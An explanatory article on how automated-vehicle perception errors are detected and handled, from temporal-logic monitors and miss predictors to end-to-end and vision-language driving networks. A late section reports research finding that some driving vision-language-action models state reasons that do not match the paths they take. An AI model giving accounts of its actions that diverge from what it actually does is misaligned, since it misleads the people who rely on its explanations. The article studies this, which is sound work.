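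Fixy also searches for objects that human annotators missed. In a scene that the researchers had checked exhaustively, it found 18 of the 24 missed objects. It works on recorded drives, so it can improve the training data but does not flag errors while a car is driving.

### Requirements written in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for stating what must hold over time. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a requirement that a new object get a class within one second and then keep it. In the Tempe crash, Uber's system broke this requirement 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 85 metres away, nearly three times the distance it needed to stop.

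Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, checked similar requirements while a simulated car was driving. One of them was roughly:

If an object scores above 0.8 and is far from the edges of the image, it must have scored above 0.7 in the previous frame.

Flagging any object that appears suddenly catches a gap in an object's detections, but also flags a real pedestrian who has just stepped out from behind a van. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule that allows for such occlusions. Under this rule, an object away from the image's edges may vanish only if another object hides it. They tested it on the human labels of KITTI, a public driving dataset, and found inconsistent occlusion labels in 17 of 21 recordings. The rule flagged three of the 390 frames in one recording.

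*SENTIL* (2026) reports the most realistic test, two hours on a real car. The monitor ran on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and checked 60 requirements 85 times a second, always finishing in time. It found 23 violations, or about one every five minutes. Three occurred in dense merging traffic, when the estimated probability of avoiding a collision fell below a set limit. A violation isn't necessarily a perception error, so the total doesn't measure how many errors the monitor found or how many false alarms it raised. *PerceMon* reports only computing times, which stayed below a millisecond with ten objects.

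Run-time monitors usually rely on the detector's list of objects, so they can't flag an object that the detector never reports. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticize the use of extra trained networks to turn sensor data into logical statements, because these networks are often brittle. They propose using a network's internal representations to compare the data with reference examples instead.

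A second sensor can reveal a missed object, but a disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines many such comparisons in a graph to identify which part of the system has failed.

### Predicting misses and recognizing the unfamiliar

Another approach is to train a second network to predict when the detector has missed something. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this on the lidar detector CenterPoint. For each frame, the software summarizes the numbers inside the detector's early and middle layers. A small network then uses the summaries from four frames to estimate the probability that the detector has missed a road user up to 50 metres ahead and within 5.5 metres to either side.

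The test data contained 6,019 frames, of which 918 had at least one miss. The published rates correspond to about these numbers of alarms:

| Share of misses to catch | Frames with a miss caught | False alarms | Alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 459 | 1,220 | 27% |
| 80% | 734 | 2,560 | 22% |
| 95% | 872 | 3,870 | 18% |

Misses occurred in 15 per cent of all frames, and an alarm at the middle setting raises the probability of a miss only to 22 per cent. Half of the frames without a miss would also trigger an alarm. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend the monitor as one signal among several. Treating a low top confidence score as a warning did worse than chance, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, at least one of which scores well. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) adds a separate, broadly trained network for cases where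 the detector has missed a person but its internal numbers look normal.

Other checks try to recognize objects unlike anything in the training data. The usual measure, defined in *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar objects that a check accepts as familiar when it correctly accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. *RUNA* (2025) reports that, at that setting, a system that treated BDD100K's road scenes as familiar wrongly accepted 9.95 and 16.85 per cent of the unfamiliar objects from two general photo collections.

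By those figures, the check also flags 5 per cent of familiar objects. In a street with 20 ordinary road users, it would raise one false alarm per frame on average. If one object in 10,000 is unfamiliar (an invented figure), every 10,000 objects would produce about 500 false alarms and an average of 0.9 correct ones. FPR95 also covers only objects for which the detector has drawn a box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that the measure therefore doesn't count unknown objects that the detector missed altogether.

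### What a car can do when it is unsure

A warning helps only if the car has a suitable response. False alarms matter less when the response is mild, such as easing off the accelerator for a second. Braking hard at every alarm from a monitor like TRIM would make a car undriveable.

The car can plan for several possibilities at once. If the classifier scores someone pushing a bicycle as 45 per cent pedestrian and 37 per cent bicyclist, the prediction software can send the planner two paths, one across the road and one along the lane. The planner then chooses a speed and course that avoid a collision in both cases. Ten objects with two possible paths each produce 1,024 combinations, and a car that guards against every possible movement will make very little progress. Planners therefore need to leave out very unlikely paths or limit the number of objects they treat this way.

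Slowing slightly while the doubt lasts can keep a safe stop possible. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph) and something uncertain is 60 metres ahead. The table shows how hard the car must then brake to stop in time if the object turns out to be a real obstacle:

| Time until the car is sure | After driving on at full speed | After slowing at 2 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 5.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
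| 2 seconds | 10.0 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |

Braking at 10 metres per second squared is about the limit for tyres on a dry road. If the object turns out to be a shadow, the car has slowed by 2 to 4 metres per second, which a following driver can normally handle. Waymo's cars now slow down in a similar way when they may be in a construction zone.

Uncertainty about position requires the same caution. While a tracked pedestrian is hidden behind a van, the tracker should increase its estimate of the position error with every frame, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends. After two seconds, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second may be up to 2.8 metres from where they disappeared. If the planner receives this range, it can leave room for the pedestrian anywhere within it.

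In fog or glare, the car can match its speed to how far it can detect objects reliably. If it can find pedestrians within distance d, needs t seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, its speed v must satisfy

v·t + v² ÷ (2a) ≤ d

If a car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, it can travel at up to 52 mph and still stop within a reliable detection range of 50 metres. If that range falls to 20 metres, the car must slow to 30 mph. It can adjust its speed this way only if it detects that its range has shrunk, which is the kind of problem Tesla's degradation detector is meant to identify.

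Handing over to a person takes longer. If a driver needs an illustrative five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 150 metres in that time. At that distance, a pedestrian may return only one or two lidar points, so the car has probably not yet detected a problem. Handing over therefore suits gradual problems, such as thickening fog, better than a single doubtful object. Instead of handing over, a Level 4 car has to find a safe place to stop, because stopping in a traffic lane creates another hazard.

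The remaining option is to keep the car away from conditions it can't handle. Engineers call the permitted roads, weather and times of day the operational design domain. Limiting this domain lets engineers put off solving a perception problem, but the car must still recognize when conditions change during a trip.

### What ISO 21448 asks of developers

An older standard, ISO 26262, covers breakdowns in a car's electronic systems, such as a loose camera cable. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers errors that occur when nothing has broken, such as when a working camera's network mistakes a shadow for a log. BSI, the British standards body, describes the scope of ISO 21448 as functions that depend on complex sensors for awareness of their surroundings.

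ISO 21448 aims to eliminate unreasonable risk from gaps in the specification, such as Uber's failure to provide for people crossing between junctions, and from inadequate performance, such as a detector losing a lead vehicle in fog. The standard gives developers guidance on designing, verifying and validating the system, and a framework for arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable. Automotive IQ's *Navigating SOTIF (ISO 21448) and Ensuring Safety in Autonomous Driving* stresses that developers also need to define the operational design domain.

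The guidance also covers activities to keep the risk acceptable after the car goes on sale. Logged alarms from run-time checks can help engineers choose which recordings to examine. But they are a poor record of missed objects, because a pedestrian whom the car neither detected nor hit may trigger no alarm.

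## Do networks that go straight from sensors to a driving path avoid these errors?

The corrections in the last two sections mostly assume that the planner works from a list of objects. An end-to-end network doesn't use such a list to connect perception to planning. It takes in camera images, sometimes with lidar and radar data, and outputs the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Engineers train it mainly on recordings of human driving, with a penalty for the distance between its path and the driver's.

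The early layers still turn sensor data into features, and later layers turn these into a path. In a modular system, engineers train the detector to match labelled boxes, whatever the planner does with them. In an end-to-end network, the penalty on the path adjusts the early layers as well. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy describes this in Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*: "The gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". (A gradient measures how much a small change in each of the network's numbers would change the penalty.)

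Few recent designs drop objects altogether. According to *SparseWorld* (2026), early end-to-end networks learned no perception tasks, but networks that do are now the dominant type. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives their training penalty as

L = L_perception + β · L_planning

The first term penalizes wrong boxes and labels, the second penalizes a wrong path, and β sets their relative weight. Depending on the design, the planning layers use the boxes, the features used to predict them, or neither.

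### What happens to a weak detection

Suppose a detector gives a distant pedestrian a confidence score of 0.42 and the threshold is 0.5. A modular planner then receives the same object list as it would for an empty road. In an end-to-end network, the features behind that score can still reach the planning layers, which may slow the car a little. Uncertainty about whether someone is a pedestrian or a bicyclist can also reach those layers. Box errors that don't change the best path, such as placing the kerb side of a parked truck half a metre too far out, don't add to the planning term of the training loss.

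But the trade-off between missed objects and phantoms remains. The planning layers still have to set a speed when a faint shape is sometimes a person and sometimes a shadow, and they learn how to do this from how drivers responded to such shapes. In effect, the threshold is spread over millions of numbers in the network, so engineers can't simply raise or lower it. Some networks also keep a cut-off. SparseDrive's planning layers use only its 50 highest-scoring detections (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *CADET*), so a pedestrian ranked 51st in a crowded street can be left out.

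If glare or fog completely hides an object from the camera, there are no useful features to pass on. Tesla's crashes in poor visibility illustrate this, although some may predate its end-to-end software.

The cause of a bad path is also harder to find. Engineers can't run the test from the first section, replacing the object list with what was really there, if the planner doesn't use a list. They can diagnose failures more easily if the network also outputs the objects it detects. But as with the objects on a car's display, a correct box around a pedestrian doesn't prove that she influenced the choice of path.

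### Crashes into vehicles the network had detected

Recorded drives are a weak test of these arguments. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the car's own motion largely explains how well a network matches a recorded path. In a closed-loop simulator, each action changes the next camera image, so errors can build up.

Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, used a simulator of this kind, NeuroNCAP, which confronts the car with another vehicle that is stationary, oncoming or approaching from the side. SparseDrive collided in 28.0 per cent of runs and another end-to-end network, DiffusionDrive, in 37.5 per cent. Both networks also output detections, and the researchers counted the other vehicle as detected if it appeared in them at least half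 the time when it was 5 to 35 metres away. By this measure, the network had detected the vehicle in about 96 per cent of collisions.

These are the results for DiffusionDrive, as shares of all runs in each row. (The last row weights every run equally, unlike the official collision rate of 37.5 per cent.)

| Other vehicle | Detected, collision | Detected, no collision | Missed, collision | Missed, no collision |
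| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stationary | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| From the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

DiffusionDrive avoided all the stationary vehicles that counted as missed. This fits the idea that weak evidence can reach the planning layers without a detection, but the "missed" vehicles may also have been detected in some frames, which could have been enough to avoid them. It collided with oncoming vehicles in 79 per cent of runs where the vehicle was missed and 56 per cent where it was detected, so misses still seem to matter when there is little time to react, although there were few such runs.

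The researchers call the collisions with detected vehicles planning failures. However, a vehicle could count as detected even if the network missed it in nearly half the frames or got its velocity wrong. When the researchers raised the required share of frames from 0.5 to 0.7, the proportion of DiffusionDrive's collisions that involved a detected vehicle fell to 89.3 per cent.

Their retraining experiment is better evidence. For each network, they generated 50 dangerous scenes that had a safe way out, and retrained only the planning layers. The collision rate fell to 12.2 per cent for SparseDrive and 19.2 per cent for DiffusionDrive. Perception had not changed, so the existing features contained enough information to avoid about half of the collisions. The best of Look's hand-written planners, which worked from UniAD's object output, avoided only 17 per cent. The networks differ, so this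 comparison does not prove that features are more useful than an object list.

Planning is poor partly because recordings of real driving contain few dangerous situations. Seyam and colleagues cite a figure of less than 0.03 per cent of driving time, which is less than 18 minutes in 1,000 hours. The added scenes contained no pedestrians or cyclists, who are easier to miss than cars, so perception errors could cause a larger share of the crashes that involve them. Perception may also matter more once planning improves. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, better detection helped the stronger of two planners mainly by reducing collisions.

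### Does it still help to train on objects?

*PRIX* (2025) reports a clear benefit from also training the network to detect objects. Trained on the path alone, its network scored 70.4 on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, and the score rose as the researchers added object detection and then semantic segmentation, which labels every part of the image. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) found only a small difference for another network, TransFuser, which scored 83.6 with perception training and 82.6 without it. The two papers use different versions of the score, so their results can't be compared directly with each other.

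The order of training can matter more. In the CARLA simulator, the network in *DiffE2E* (2025) kept to its lane poorly when it learned perception and planning together from the start. Its driving score was 18.2, 78 per cent lower than with two-stage training. Letting the path penalty adjust the whole network at once therefore doesn't necessarily improve perception.

The planner in *MAP* (Yin, Kan and Watzenig, 2025) receives road-map features, a camera-based view from above and the car's own motion. UniV2X, the comparison system, also gives its planner the outputs of its other modules. MAP's path was closer to the human driver's, with an average error of 2.48 metres against 3.46, but it led to a collision more often (0.94 against 0.34 per cent). UniV2X also corrects its path in a final step that MAP leaves out, so the extra collisions may be unrelated to object information.

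### Braking for the wrong object

*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested how errors in information about traffic lights and similar elements affect a planner. The researchers removed some elements, invented others and changed their estimated distance. They report that performance declined gradually, as one would hope from a planner that has learned to work with imperfect detections.

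Guo and colleagues deleted the features of one detected object at a time inside SparseDrive and recomputed the path, covering 4,016 objects in 81 recorded frames. They classed an object as relevant or irrelevant mainly by whether it was in or moving towards the car's path and how soon it could collide with the car. On average, removing a relevant object changed the path 9.5 times as much as removing an irrelevant one. In single frames, however, the most influential irrelevant object could change the path as much as a relevant one.

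This could cause phantom braking even when every detection is correct. If drivers in the training data often slowed near a certain kind of roadside object for some other reason, the network may learn to slow for the object itself. Guo and colleagues built a simple artificial planner with this fault, which braked for mailboxes and billboards. In the scene with the largest effect, it travelled 23.0 metres with the irrelevant objects present and 35.9 metres with them removed. The effect was much smaller in SparseDrive, where removing the irrelevant objects changed the average path error by less than 0.1 metres, so a standard test on recorded drives would hardly show the problem.

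Their rule can also be too strict, because a careful driver may slow for a parked van outside the lane in case a child is behind it. The rule relies on SparseDrive's own detections, so it cannot show the effect of an object the network missed.

### Driving models that invent objects

A vision-language model learns from images and text and can describe a scene in words. Some driving networks use one to write a short explanation, such as "slowing for a pedestrian", before they output a path. Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not there, an error researchers call hallucination.

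*Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (2026) asked several models to list the cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and other road objects in nuScenes images. It counts invented objects, omitted objects and wrong numbers of objects as hallucinations, and divides their total by the number of objects in the true list and the model's list, counting objects that appear in both only once. Suppose an image contains a car, a bus and a pedestrian, and the model lists a car, a bus and a bicycle. The bicycle is invented and the pedestrian is omitted, so the ratio is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5, although only the bicycle is a phantom. The instructions also excluded people on pavements, so listing a real pedestrian there could count as a hallucination.

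*A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) deliberately provoked such errors by using small models with settings that made their output more varied, and it warns against treating the results as the models' best performance. In both studies the models described images but did not drive, so their hallucinations did not affect a driving path.

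*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that do output a path. For three of them, the researchers edited the camera images to remove objects that the model had given as its reason, 425 in all. None of the new explanations mentioned the removed object. This is good evidence that these models do not name such objects merely out of habit. However, the researchers did not count how often the explanations mentioned other objects that were not there.

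The researchers also rewrote the explanations without changing the images. With Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model, changing the meaning shifted the path 14 to 19 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did, after they subtracted the effect of rewording alone. AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the text was deleted or replaced with filler than when its meaning changed. An invented object in the explanation may therefore have little effect on the driving, but a correct explanation is also weak evidence that the car will respond properly.

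The researchers also checked whether the path ended on the side that the model's own explanation had named:

| Model | Test scenes | Path ended on the stated side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoVLA | DriveLM | 187 of 202 |
| AutoVLA | PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 |

Bends in the road may explain some of the mismatches. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that follows its lane for 60 metres ends up 1.8 metres to one side of straight ahead, which can outweigh a small nudge the other way. But left and right bends should largely cancel out over 155 scenes, and Alpamayo-1.5's typical end points for "left" and "right" still differed by only a centimetre. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the models with the most accurate paths were among the most likely to give reasons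 that did not match their actions.

### What Waymo, Tesla and NVIDIA say they use

The three companies' descriptions of their systems are their own claims, and outsiders can check little of them.

Waymo combines the two approaches. It says in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) that the parts of its network exchange learned features and can be trained together end to end. The network also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and the road layout, which Waymo uses for safety checks, simulation and evaluation. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) still lists objects alongside the sensor features. A vision-language model helps with unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane, but Waymo considers such models too slow for real-time control.

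Waymo uses a separate layer to check every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The company calls this layer essential because failures of a pure end-to-end network are hard to explain. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, similarly argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument, since a shortcut would help newer rivals catch up.

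Waymo calls the checking layer independent but does not say in either post whether the layer has its own perception. If it relies on the same detected objects as the planner, both could miss the same pedestrian. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) points out that checking a path also requires accurate predictions of other road users, which an end-to-end planner does not guarantee. The paper's monitors instead learn which planner outputs tend to precede collisions, and trigger braking. One of Waymo's cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio four months after the company described its checking layer, so the layer evidently does not catch every dangerous path.

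Tesla has replaced its older modular code with an end-to-end network, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Elluswamy acknowledged in that article that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but said that human values were difficult to write as code. According to Teslarati, he also says Tesla has built tools to interpret and test the network, including one that reconstructs the scene in 3D. Tesla's display still shows surrounding road users, and NHTSA could tell from Tesla's answers that FSD had lost or never detected certain vehicles. Some part of the software therefore seems to output objects, but this evidence doesn't show how much they influence the path.

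NVIDIA, which supplies driving software to carmakers, describes two systems in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. An end-to-end system does the main driving, and a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and sets limits. NVIDIA's product page for the software says the end-to-end system runs Alpamayo. But Converge Digest's *NVIDIA aligns open reasoning models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes the Alpamayo models as large "teachers" from which developers derive smaller models for cars. These descriptions can both be true if the cars run a derived model, in which case the mismatches that Manalu and colleagues found may not occur in that model.

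A second system of this kind can detect an obstacle that the end-to-end network ignores. But it also needs a detection threshold, so engineers must again choose between braking for phantoms and ignoring the pedestrian detected with a confidence of only 0.42.
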